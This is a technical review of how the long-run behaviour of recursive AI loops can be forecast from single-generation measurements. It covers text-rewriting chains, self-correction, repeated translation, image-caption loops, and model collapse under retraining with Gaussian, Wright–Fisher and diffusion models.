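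Another experiment looked at a preference that the model already had, for common words. In each generation a model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more for the next:

| Common words among the 20 starting acronyms | Common words at the end |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 93% |
| 40% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% |

All the loops moved towards common words. Four ended close together, as expected if there is a single end state. The loop that began at 10% may only have been slower, or it may have been near a second peak, and we can't tell which from the final shares.

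The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B in a continuing loop with direct preference optimization, and its answers grew longer from round to round. This is weaker evidence that the loop amplifies the model's own prior, because another language model chose the preferred answers in each round and may have favoured length. When the researchers told that judge to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed. In most later experiments with retrained models, traits did not amplify, so a developer should not assume that a preference will grow just because the base model has it.

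### Whether a trained network has a prior

Griffiths and Kalish use the word "prior" broadly, to cover everything that makes a learner more inclined to adopt one hypothesis than another, including memory limits and earlier experience. The learner doesn't have to store or calculate probabilities. In this sense, a network's prior would show in how much evidence the network needs to learn something.

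Neural networks have such preferences, and recursive training can magnify them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) on quantifiers, which are words such as "some" and "most". Many quantifiers are monotone. For example, "some" is monotone because "some birds sing loudly" implies "some birds sing". Small networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily, and in chains of 300 generations with ten networks in each, monotone quantifiers emerged from random starting points. This result supports predicting the direction of change, but predicting the end state also requires knowing how strong the preference is and how the network chooses.

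Training probably resembles maximising more than sampling. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. The end state could then depend on the amount of data and on chance ties, as it did with the dialects. Ren and colleagues add that developers usually stop training before the model fully fits its data, which also departs from Bayes' rule.

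A restarting loop gives every generation the same preferences. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) chose this design for that reason in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, but one of their measures of language structure still rose for three generations before falling below its starting value. In a continuing loop, each learner starts from its predecessor's posterior instead of the original prior. If the word learner did this, it would add each generation's examples to all the earlier ones. New examples would on average repeat the rate it had already learned, so nothing would pull it back towards an even split, and each lineage would settle permanently at its own rate.

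Developers can measure a trait directly, as Perez and colleagues did, without assuming anything about what the model believes. If they want to use the theorem, they can first test it within a single generation by varying the amount of data. If a word learner with a prior of weight 1 moves from a rate of 90% to 86.4% with ten examples, it should move from 90% to 83.3% with five examples and to 88.1% with twenty. If the estimated weight changes with the number of examples, the learner does not have one fixed prior of this kind, and its long-run behaviour may differ from the forecast.

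## Tests with language models that pass text along

Text chains are the cheapest way to test a forecast made from one generation of measurements, because running thousands of them costs far less than training a few models. Several groups have run chains of five to a thousand generations. Most studied what happened over the whole chain without trying to predict it from single steps. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the exact numbers matter less than how the chains behave.

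Perez and colleagues ran the widest set of experiments, combining six models, 20 human-written texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times for 50 generations, producing 1,800 chains. To see whether texts kept changing after the first rewrite, they compared the distribution of each property at every later generation with its distribution at generation one. In most cases the two distributions grew further apart until the difference was statistically significant, though this happened less often when the models only had to rephrase. The distribution of toxicity soon narrowed to a peak near zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

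Perez and colleagues concluded that a model's output after one interaction is not enough to predict its long-term behaviour. This is true of the output, but the conclusion does not extend to transition probabilities. In the slow two-state chain, 2% of models have the habit after one generation and 52% after fifty, and the transition matrix predicts the later figure exactly.

The same applies to rankings. In one example, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only the first outputs would have picked the wrong model. The example rests on a single starting text with five runs per model, so it does not show how common such reversals are. Single steps could also have revealed it. Suppose average toxicity x follows these rules:

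| Model | Rule | Start | After 1 generation | After 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | next x = 0.06 + 0.4x | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| B | next x = 0.01 + 0.6x | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.025 |

Model A removes toxicity faster but leaves more of it in the end. To find this out in one generation, the developer also has to give both models some mild texts. Model A raises the toxicity of a text at 0.05 to 0.08, while model B lowers it to 0.04.

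### Attractors from a fitted line

Perez and colleagues fitted a line predicting the score at generation 50 from the score of the human text, and took the line's fixed point as the attractor. The slope was between −1 and 1 in all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, so every combination had an attractor by their definition, although noise can also produce a slope below 1.

Suppose the models preserve the tone of every text through every rewrite. The positivity score depends heavily on ratings of individual words, so suppose also that 20% of the variance in scores comes from word choices that are unrelated to tone and change with each rewrite. A line fitted to predict last scores from first scores then has a slope of 0.8, and its fixed point is the average score of the starting texts. The method would estimate a weak attractor there even though the tone never changes, and starting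 texts with a different average score would give a different attractor.

Comparing slopes over two time spans would help distinguish a real attractor from noise. If texts approach a real attractor with a slope of 0.97 per generation, the slope falls to 0.74 over ten generations and 0.22 over fifty. If noise alone lowers the slope, it is 0.8 over both spans. Perez and colleagues fitted lines over both spans and published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison.

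Noise in the starting scores can't explain all of their results. Every model and instruction began with the same 20 texts, and therefore the same noise, so the differences between instructions must have another cause. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. In a follow-up with Llama3-8B, attraction also grew as the requested changes went from "very minor" to "radical", for every property except length.

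The line also cannot represent the two clusters of positivity in the Llama chains. In a hypothetical example, chains start evenly spread between −1 and 1 and all end at either −0.9 or 0.9, with 80% ending on the side where they began. The fitted line has a slope of 0.81 and a fixed point at 0, where no chain ends.

As a check, the researchers fitted new lines using only the first ten generations and compared the predicted attractors by eye with the texts at generation 50. The texts had moved towards the predicted positions, although one prediction fell outside the range of the plot. This is some support for forecasting from ten generations of measurements, but not from one. The forecast and the outcome also came from the same chains, so any chance variation in the first ten generations affected both.

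A line fitted to averages can also miss rare jumps. When Mistral-7B was continuing a text about Xiangqi, a Chinese board game, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in generation 14. By generation 45 the text was almost all hashtags. Because hashtags produced outliers, Perez and colleagues removed them before their main analysis. But these outliers are valuable for a forecast, since a state that chains seldom enter but rarely leave can dominate in the long run.

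### A forecast from one round

A proper test would estimate the rule from single steps, starting from texts across the whole range. Many of these texts should be model-written, because a chain contains only model-written text after its first step. Researchers would then write down a forecast for particular generations, run new chains, and compare the forecast's error with that of a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing changes after generation one. No study seems to have done all of this for properties like positivity or toxicity.

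Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a related but different kind of chain in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. A model answers a question, then sees the question again with its own last answer and can revise it. The state is whether the answer is correct, so this is again the two-state chain. If a is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct and b the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong, accuracy should approach a/(a + b).

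The researchers measured both rates in one round of correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight question sets, including mathematics and programming. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, which approached the predicted limit without exceeding it. Changing the accuracy of the first answers did not change the final accuracy, as expected if there is one stationary distribution. This is the best evidence so far that one generation of measurements can predict a chain of language-model outputs.

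This test is still fairly easy to pass. The formula automatically reproduces the measured round, so only rounds two to five test its predictions, and the researchers compared the curves by plotting them together. Each round also includes the original question, which limits how far the answers can drift, whereas a model in a rewriting chain is never given the original text again.

The forecast also treats all questions alike, which can cause large errors. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

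| Questions | Correct at the start | Correct answers that stay correct | Wrong answers that become correct | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 60% | 92% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| All, from pooled rates | 40% | 86% | 23% | 63% (forecast) |

The true long-run accuracy is 52%, the average of 92% and 11%. The pooled forecast is too high because, after a round or two, most of the remaining wrong answers are to hard questions, and the model rarely corrects those. By round five, the forecast is 61% and the true accuracy is 52%. Yang and colleagues checked that their pooled rates stayed roughly constant between rounds, so the overestimate was probably much smaller in their data. Where it is large, a developer can forecast each type of question separately and average the results.

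Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured single steps in finer detail. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked for another such word, 20,000 times per model. They wanted to know whether the chains are reversible, meaning that in the long run they move equally often in each direction between any two words. This property, also called detailed balance, would make forecasting much easier. If a reversible chain turns word f into word g 6% of the time and g into f 2% of the time, g must be three times as common as f in the long run, whatever the other transition probabilities are.

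Reversibility also implies that, for any three words, multiplying the transition probabilities around the loop gives the same result in both directions. With GPT-5 Nano, which produced 645 different valid words, this held within sampling error for 140 sets of three words. But the test can only use sets with moves in both directions between every pair, so it excludes one-way moves, which would break reversibility. The shortcut still needs to be checked against the word frequencies in long chains.

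The other two models explored very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five valid words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced thirteen before it began alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE".

### Cycles and endless new sentences

Ordinary sentences fall into cycles too. Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and had four models rephrase each one 50 times in a row. With greedy decoding, the chains typically soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. With random sampling, they produced many more distinct sentences.

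A chain that alternates between two sentences has a stationary distribution but never approaches it, like the earlier chain in which every model did the opposite of its predecessor. The forecast for any generation therefore depends on whether its number is odd or even. A developer can remove this dependence by counting two rewrites as one generation, or by averaging a property over two consecutive generations.

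Different starting sentences can lead to different cycles, which is a harder problem. Each cycle is a separate recurrent class, so long-run averages depend on the starting sentences. To forecast the average length of the final sentences, for example, a developer would need to know which cycle each starting sentence leads to. In practice this means running the chains, which takes little compute if they settle within a few steps.

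With sampling, the difficulty is that chains may not settle at all within any practical number of steps. Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini chains to 500 rewrites, with 150 starting sentences from each source:

| Source | Distinct sentences in first 50 rewrites | Distinct sentences in all 500 | Chains still producing new sentences in last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24 | 104 | 67% |
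| Book summaries | 24 | 106 | 66% |
| News | 31 | 163 | 76% |

New sentences became rarer. In the film-script chains, one appeared about every second rewrite at first and about every fifth or sixth later. But most chains were still producing new sentences at the end, so their final sentence frequencies were not long-run frequencies.

Geng and colleagues estimated transition matrices from the first half of each chain, and these still had some predictive value. In the long run, a sentence with stationary probability π comes back every 1/π steps on average. The gaps between appearances predicted this way correlated with those in the second half at 0.53 to 0.73.

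In one sampled chain, Llama-3.1-8B started from the five-word sentence "We begin with a prologue" and by generation 50 had produced a 36-word sentence about setting the stage and laying a solid foundation. If sentences kept growing without limit, the chain would have no stationary distribution, because it would eventually leave any finite range of lengths and never return. Qwen2.5-7B, started from the same sentence with the same sampling settings, was still switching between "begin" and "start" at generation 50.

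A forecast can be useful even if the sentences never settle. If a developer only cares about tone, the distribution of positivity scores can stay the same while new sentences keep appearing.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found looser cycles, in which a text returns in almost the same words. They had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds and compared each text with the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The cycles persisted when they raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random, and when they switched randomly between four prompts or four models.

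However, these chains were less random than the ones Geng and colleagues sampled, because at each round the model wrote ten paraphrases and the researchers kept the most probable one. Keeping a random one instead weakened the cycles.

Such cycles make the size of a single step a poor guide to how far a text will drift. With a prompt requiring varied grammar, a single paraphrase typically differed from its source by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 because the second paraphrase undid much of the first. When Wang and colleagues showed the model its last two texts and asked for one that differed from both, the chains moved to a three-step cycle. In that version the state is a pair of texts, so a matrix measured on single texts would not predict the cycle.

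### Facts lost in translation

Repeated translation can gradually destroy a text's meaning. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. After each round, a stronger model checked what fraction of the text's statements agreed with the original.

In one news item, a lorry driver received a fine after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. By round 10, a bus had received the fine. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation, and by round 100, a small car was receiving it instead.

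For news articles, the average loss of accuracy per round was:

| Model | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Random choice of the two at each step | 0.007 | 0.035 |

These rates can't continue indefinitely, because a score that starts at 1 and loses 0.038 per round would fall below zero by round 27. They also don't determine where the chains end. In three more complicated set-ups with several languages and models, accuracy ranged from 0.054 to 0.075 at round 10 but was 0.04 in all three by round 100.

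Extrapolating from the first round can also overstate the eventual loss. When Mohamed and colleagues set the temperature close to zero for translation through French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed constant. At a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The nearly deterministic chains probably soon reached a text that translated back into itself, so no more facts were lost. If each round destroyed 1% of the surviving facts, 37% would remain after 100 rounds, but 98% would remain if the chain reached a fixed text after two rounds. A developer who measured only the first round's loss could not distinguish these cases.

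In the mixed chains through Thai, the loss was much closer to Mistral's than to Llama's. This makes sense if the better translator cannot restore facts that the worse one has already dropped. Perez and colleagues also mixed two models and found that the attractor often, but not always, lay between the models' own attractors. Averaging two separate forecasts is therefore unsafe. A developer with a transition matrix for each model should combine the matrices first and then solve for the long run. The right combination is the average of the matrices, weighted by how often each model acts, if the model at each step is chosen at random, or the product of the matrices if the models take turns.

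### Images that seem to have settled

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) alternated between pictures and words in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. One model drew an image, another described it in at most 50 words, and the first drew a new image from the description. They ran 100 varied prompts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 chains of 100 rounds each. The chains ended in generic scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, which they sorted into 12 themes.

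Using an automatic clustering method, the researchers found 12 themes in all the data together but between 14 and 20 at each temperature separately, so 12 is probably not a count of attractors. The convergence itself is clearer, since chains from very different prompts ended in similar scenes.

It is harder to tell whether the chains had finished moving. The average change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, but a slow chain also changes in small steps. In the slow two-state example, the share with the habit never changes by more than two percentage points in a generation, yet it eventually goes from 0% to 67%. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) similarly found that successive images were usually very similar from the second round onward, took this as rapid convergence, and used a single round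 in its large experiments.

In longer runs, some chains that had looked stable since about round 100 suddenly switched to another theme several hundred rounds later, according to Milton in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer…*. Short runs can miss such switches. If each chain had a 0.2% chance of switching in each round, 82% would show no switch in 100 rounds, but only 14% would show none in 1,000.

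The themes therefore resemble groups of states that a chain rarely moves between. Their shares at round 100 may mostly reflect which theme each chain reached first, and the long-run shares could be quite different. To predict them, researchers would have to start many runs inside each theme and count the switches between themes. Hintze and colleagues looked at a few longer runs but did not analyse them systematically.

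### From text chains to retraining

Text chains can show which way a model tends to push the texts it rewrites. They are also a good first test for a forecasting method, because the rule stays fixed. If a method fails there, a developer has little reason to trust it in a continuing loop, where the learner changes as well.

However, the results do not transfer directly to retraining. Text chains evolve separately, so a strange sentence in one has no effect on the others. In a retraining loop, the next model learns from the whole collection, and a phrase that is common in one part of the data can spread to the rest. Rare material can also vanish from the training data, like the word in the earlier example that appears in one text out of a thousand. Geng and colleagues similarly note that repeated training on model output tends to reduce variety, but repeated rewriting by a fixed model can increase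 it. In their sampled chains, one sentence led to a hundred others.

The two kinds of loop also have different fixed points. In a text chain, a fixed point is a text that the model returns unchanged. For retraining, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines a fixed point as a whole distribution of text that stays the same when a model learns from it and writes new text for the next model.

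A language with only two letters shows the difference between running a fixed model and retraining on its output. Suppose a model chooses each letter by looking at the one before. After an A it writes B 20% of the time, and after a B it writes A 10% of the time. Any long text it writes will be about 67% B, whichever letter comes first. A new model trained on an unlimited amount of this text learns the same probabilities, so the distribution reproduces itself. But a model with 5% and 5%, whose texts are half B, would also reproduce itself, as would one with almost any other pair of probabilities. The retraining loop therefore has infinitely many possible long-run distributions and no tendency to move from one to another. Any drift in the loop must come from something that does not show up in the fixed model's behaviour, such as a limited amount of training data or a filter that favours some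 texts over others.

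## Retraining loops whose long run can be calculated

A retraining loop can lose almost everything it started with even if none of its models is biased, because each generation learns from a finite sample. Such decline is called model collapse. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, quote the 2023 definition by Shumailov and colleagues, "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. Different researchers measure collapse as growing error, shrinking variety or falling quality, and a loop can collapse by one measure but not another.

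### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest case is a Gaussian, or normal distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. Draw N numbers from it, estimate the mean and variance from those numbers, treat the estimates as the next model, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed this loop. With the unbiased variance estimate, which divides the sum of squared distances from the sample mean by N − 1,

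next variance = present variance × χ²/(N − 1)

where χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is N − 1, so the expected change in the variance is exactly zero in every generation. Yet the variance goes to zero with certainty.

Both statements are true because the changes multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original, not 100%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average change in the logarithm of the variance is about −1/(N − 1) per generation. At N = 100, this halves the median variance in about 68 generations:

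| Generation | Average variance | Median variance | Runs with more variance than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 48% |
| 68 | 1 | 0.50 | 28% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.006 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1% |

A few runs with enormous variances keep the average variance at 1, so a developer who measured it after one generation would see no drift, however many runs they averaged. They could average the logarithm of the variance instead, but it changes by only −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across runs, so they would need about 1,600 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the drift. The developer can skip the measurement here because the forecast can be calculated from N alone.

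Estimating the variance by dividing by N instead of N − 1 lowers the expected variance by 1% per generation and halves the median variance in about 34 generations. With either estimate, the mean takes random steps that shrink with the variance. We can therefore forecast that every run will end at a single number, but that number differs between runs and can't be forecast.

Suresh and colleagues proved an upper limit on the time to collapse that is proportional to N, the number of samples per generation, and concluded that collapse could be very slow when N is large. With a million samples per generation, the median variance takes about 700,000 generations to halve.

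*Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the variance survives if and only if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the generation number. It also shows that the distance from the original distribution stays finite even when the variance vanishes, so whether this loop collapses depends on the definition of collapse. Even when the variance is certain to vanish, it can shrink too slowly to matter in practice. In the borderline case, where the sample size grows exactly in proportion to the generation number, the median variance goes to zero, but with 100t samples at generation t it takes about 10³⁰ generations to halve.

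### Rare words and the Wright–Fisher model

Words disappear by the same kind of chance. Suppose a model stores only the frequency of each word and writes N words at random according to those frequencies, and the next model gets its frequencies by counting those words. Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. In it, each generation is a random sample of the one before, and gene variants die out by chance, through random changes in frequency called genetic drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* points out that the match is exact for single-word frequencies.

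As in the ten-slot example, a word's expected frequency never changes, but eventually only one word is left. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this end state total collapse and prove that it is certain for a simple next-word model that learns only from its predecessor's output.

Variety can be measured by H, the probability that two randomly chosen words differ. The expected value of H is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. At N = 100 it halves in 69 generations, almost the same time as the Gaussian's median variance takes to halve.

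Rare words vanish much sooner. From a formula that Suresh and colleagues derived, one can calculate the chance that a word is still in use, provided it makes up only a small part of a large text:

| Uses in the original data | Still in use at generation 10 | At generation 100 | At generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 86% | 18% |

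The time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how many times it appeared at the start. Its average number of uses across all runs does not change, so in the 2% of runs where a word that began with one use survives to generation 100, it appears about 50 times on average.

### How well trained models follow the forecast

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the Wright–Fisher forecast on trained models. The simplest were trigram models, which choose each word by looking at the previous two. Le trained them on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, had each write a text of the same length for the next, and continued for twelve generations. Starting from the word counts alone, with no fitted parameter, Le predicted what share of the rare words would remain in the training text:

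| Fresh human text per generation (Darwin) | Rare words left at generation 12 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 49% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% |

The forecast was off by at most three percentage points in every generation for both books. This is a strong result, though trigram models are close to the pure word-counting models that the theory describes.

A pretrained neural network followed the forecast less closely. Le ran a restarting loop with OPT-125m, a small language model, on text from Wikipedia. With no fresh text, the first copy kept 75% of the rare words, slightly fewer than the forecast of 78%. By generation ten, 59% remained, compared with a forecast of 33%. A developer who checked the forecast after only one generation would have concluded that the network loses rare words faster than chance, which was wrong for the later generations. Le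 attributes the slower loss to starting every generation from the same pretrained weights, which contain rare words that the training text has lost.

Le also taught OPT-125m where 2,000 fictional people live, and let some of them move between generations. If φ is the chance that fresh text alone teaches the model a fact, σ the chance that model-written text passes the fact on, and u the chance that the fact has changed, then the share q of facts that the model knows follows

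next q = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

This is the two-state chain again, and its states are knowing and not knowing a fact. Le estimated φ and σ from restarting loops in which nobody moved, then predicted the accuracy in loops where people moved. The average error was 2.3 percentage points for facts of medium frequency. But the calibration used whole ten-generation runs, so the result does not show that one generation would have been enough.

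The same rule described continuing loops poorly. With 30% fresh text and no moves, models in the restarting loop recalled 19% of the facts, while models in the continuing loop recalled 65%, because each continuing model added new facts to those already in its weights. The continuing models even recalled more than models that restarted each generation and trained only on fresh text, which recalled 55%.

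Networks can also lose variety faster or slower than chance predicts. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that two kinds of small sequence model collapsed more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image model collapsed faster because it favoured its most common outputs. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable number to the Wright–Fisher copying step, so a developer may need to measure only that number to correct the forecast.

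### A steady bias and a share of fresh data

Now suppose that each model also adds a small bias b to whatever it learns, such as making texts slightly more positive than its training data. Let the offset be the difference between a model's output and human text. If a share r of each generation's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model, then

next offset = (1 − r) × present offset + b

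The offset stops growing when the fresh data remove as much as the bias adds, which happens at b/r. For b = 0.01, starting from human data:

| Fresh human share | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | no limit |

The second eigenvalue is 1 − r, so the distance to the end state halves about every 7 generations with 10% fresh data and every 69 with 1%. Calculating the long-run offset multiplies any error in measuring b by 1/r. If the developer knows b only to within 0.005, the long-run offset with 1% fresh data could be from 0.5 to 1.5.

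*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result with the same factor. Its upper bound on the error after t generations multiplies the shift from one generation by [1 − (1 − r)^t]/r. The true error may be smaller, for example if the shifts in different generations point in different directions and partly cancel.

The bias formula depends on the share of human data, but the loss of variety depends mainly on the number of human samples. Gilestro calculated that if each generation adds m fresh human samples to a much larger set of model-written ones, variety settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One fresh sample per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the data set is. Ten samples limit bias much less. The offset settles at 20b in a set of 200, where they make up 5% of the data, and at 2,000b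 in a set of 20,000.

Ten samples also don't protect any particular rare item, since they would usually miss a word that appears in one text out of a thousand.

### When the bias depends on the state

The formula b/r assumes that a model passes on its predecessor's offset unchanged and then adds a constant. If the model instead multiplies the offset by s, the loop is stable only if s(1 − r) is below 1. In an earlier example, each model used a word 1.2 times as often as it appeared in the training data, so the rate of use levels off only if human text makes up more than a sixth of the data.

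In 2024, Bertrand and colleagues proved a stability condition for a broad class of generative models. According to the summary in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), the loop is stable if the first model is close enough to the human data and the proportion of human data is large enough. The condition is local, so it doesn't guarantee stability when the first model is far from the human data.

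Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied a bias that changes with the state. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes a model's common words more common. For a model that otherwise learns perfectly, the end state satisfies

x = (1 − r) × τ(x) + r × human frequency

where x is a word's frequency in the training data and τ(x) its frequency in the model's output after the temperature adjustment.

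Suppose human writers choose the first of two words 60% of the time, and the model samples at a temperature of 0.8. A model trained on human text then uses that word 62.4% of the time, a bias (b) of 2.4 points. If half the training data is fresh (r = 0.5), b/r predicts a long-run drift of about 5 points, to 65%, which is close to the true 66%. With 10% fresh data it predicts 84%, but the true figure is 95% because the bias grows as the word becomes more common.

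With 10% fresh data, the loop also has another attractor. If the word has a frequency of 30% in the initial training set, the models end up using it only 12% of the time, even though the fresh text still contains it 60% of the time. Marchi and colleagues proved that with enough human data, the loop ends up close to the same state wherever it starts. They also found that a large vocabulary requires more human data than earlier work had implied.

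### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the loops described so far, each generation's data replace the previous set. Developers could instead keep all the old data and add the new data to them. According to Turgeman and Tirer, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that degradation stays bounded when data accumulate but can grow without limit when each new set replaces the last.

When a Gaussian is refitted with the unbiased variance estimate and each generation's data replace the last, the expected squared error of the mean is 100 times as large at generation 100 as at generation one. Turgeman and Tirer proved that if the data accumulate instead, this error never exceeds twice its first value, whatever share of the data the models generated. With batches of equal size, new data make up a half of the total, then a third, then a quarter, so the chance errors they add to the mean have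 variances proportional to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These variances add up to 0.64 of the first generation's error.

This gives the developer a limit on all later generations from the first one alone, but only for chance errors. A steady bias adds up differently. With batches of equal size and no fresh data, the offset after t generations is

b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

which has no upper limit. It grows very slowly, though, reaching 5.2b at generation 100 and 7.5b at generation 1,000, compared with 100b and 1,000b when data are replaced. If each new batch contains a share r of fresh human data, the offset again ends at b/r, but for r = 1% it would take an astronomical number of generations to get there.

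Without a bias, fresh data do better than limit the error. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the Gaussian loop returns to the true distribution if every new batch contains some fixed share of human data, however small. The share can even fall towards zero, provided that the sum over all generations of

fresh share of the new batch × new batch's share of all data

is infinite. With equal batches, a fresh share that falls like 1/log t is enough, while one that falls like 1/√t is not. The models do not need to know which samples are human. But when models write more than half of each batch, the return to the truth is slower than it would be with human data alone, and it becomes extremely slow as the human share approaches zero.

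Accumulation also helped Le's trigram models, which kept all their rare words for twelve generations. Their perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly they predict it, still rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, compared with 4.1 for Melville and 7.7 for Darwin without accumulation or fresh text.

### The limit for diffusion models

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives the whole long-run distribution for diffusion models, which generate most AI images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, then generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Developers usually stop slightly before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable. This leaves a little noise in the output, and the next model learns that noise as if it were part of the data.

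Write U for the operation that slightly shrinks the data towards zero and adds this leftover noise. If learning is otherwise perfect, each generation follows the rule

next distribution = U applied to [r × human data + (1 − r) × present distribution]

In the limit, the output is a mixture of human data that has gone through U different numbers of times. A share r has gone through once, r(1 − r) twice, r(1 − r)² three times, and so on. The average number of passes is 1/r, so 10% fresh data leads to ten rounds of noise on average. This mixture is the counterpart of b/r for a whole distribution. Without fresh data, the loop ends in pure noise.

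Khelifa and colleagues also calculated what happens to coarse and fine features separately. They split the distribution into components called Hermite modes. Low-degree modes describe broad properties such as the mean and the spread, and high-degree modes describe details such as separate peaks and the shape of the tails. Each mode has its own retention c, the fraction of its strength that survives one generation, and in the long run the fraction that remains is

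rc / [1 − (1 − r)c]

For one amount of leftover noise, this gives:

| Degree of the mode | Left after one generation | Long run, 10% fresh data | Long run, 1% fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 49% | 9% |
| 50 | 61% | 13% | 1.5% |

If the developer can measure how much of each feature is retained in one generation, the formula directly gives that feature's long-run strength. Khelifa and colleagues compare the process to a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations through and blocks fast ones. They also prove that the compounding disappears if developers stop closer and closer to the end in later generations, so that the leftover noise shrinks to zero.

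Real models make other errors too. The researchers proved that if these errors are bounded, the loop stays within a fixed distance of the calculated limit, and that a persistent error in any one mode grows by a factor of at most 1/r. They then trained models for eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with fresh shares from 10% to 90%. The models moved towards the calculated limit and stopped a short distance from it. They moved faster with more fresh data.

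In the ideal theory, leftover noise adds fine-grained variation between neighbouring pixels, but the generated images visibly lost it. Khelifa and colleagues attribute this to smoothing by the trained network, which outweighed the effect of the noise. The calculated limit can therefore be nearly right for the distribution as a whole and still predict the wrong direction of change for a particular feature.

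### Image settings that the first generation ranked wrongly

Yoon and colleagues studied a restarting loop in which they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image model, on a few hundred to a thousand captioned pictures. The fine-tuned model generated one new picture for each caption, and these pictures became the next training set. The team repeated this for six generations with Pokémon, handwriting-style drawings, butterflies and celebrity photographs.

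The guidance scale was the setting with the largest effect. At each step, the model makes one estimate with the caption and one without it, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between them. A higher scale usually produces pictures that fit the caption better but vary less. The researchers measured quality by the distance between the generated and original pictures in the features that another network extracts from them. They defined the rate of decline as the average increase in this distance per generation.

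Over a middle range of settings, raising the guidance scale improved the first generation but sped up the decline. For the Pokémon pictures, a scale of 7.5, a common choice, gave slightly better first-generation results than 2.5, but the pictures began to deteriorate in the third generation and were far worse by the sixth. A developer who chose by first-generation quality would have picked the wrong setting. At the extremes, scales of 1 and 10 gave both a worse first generation and a faster decline.

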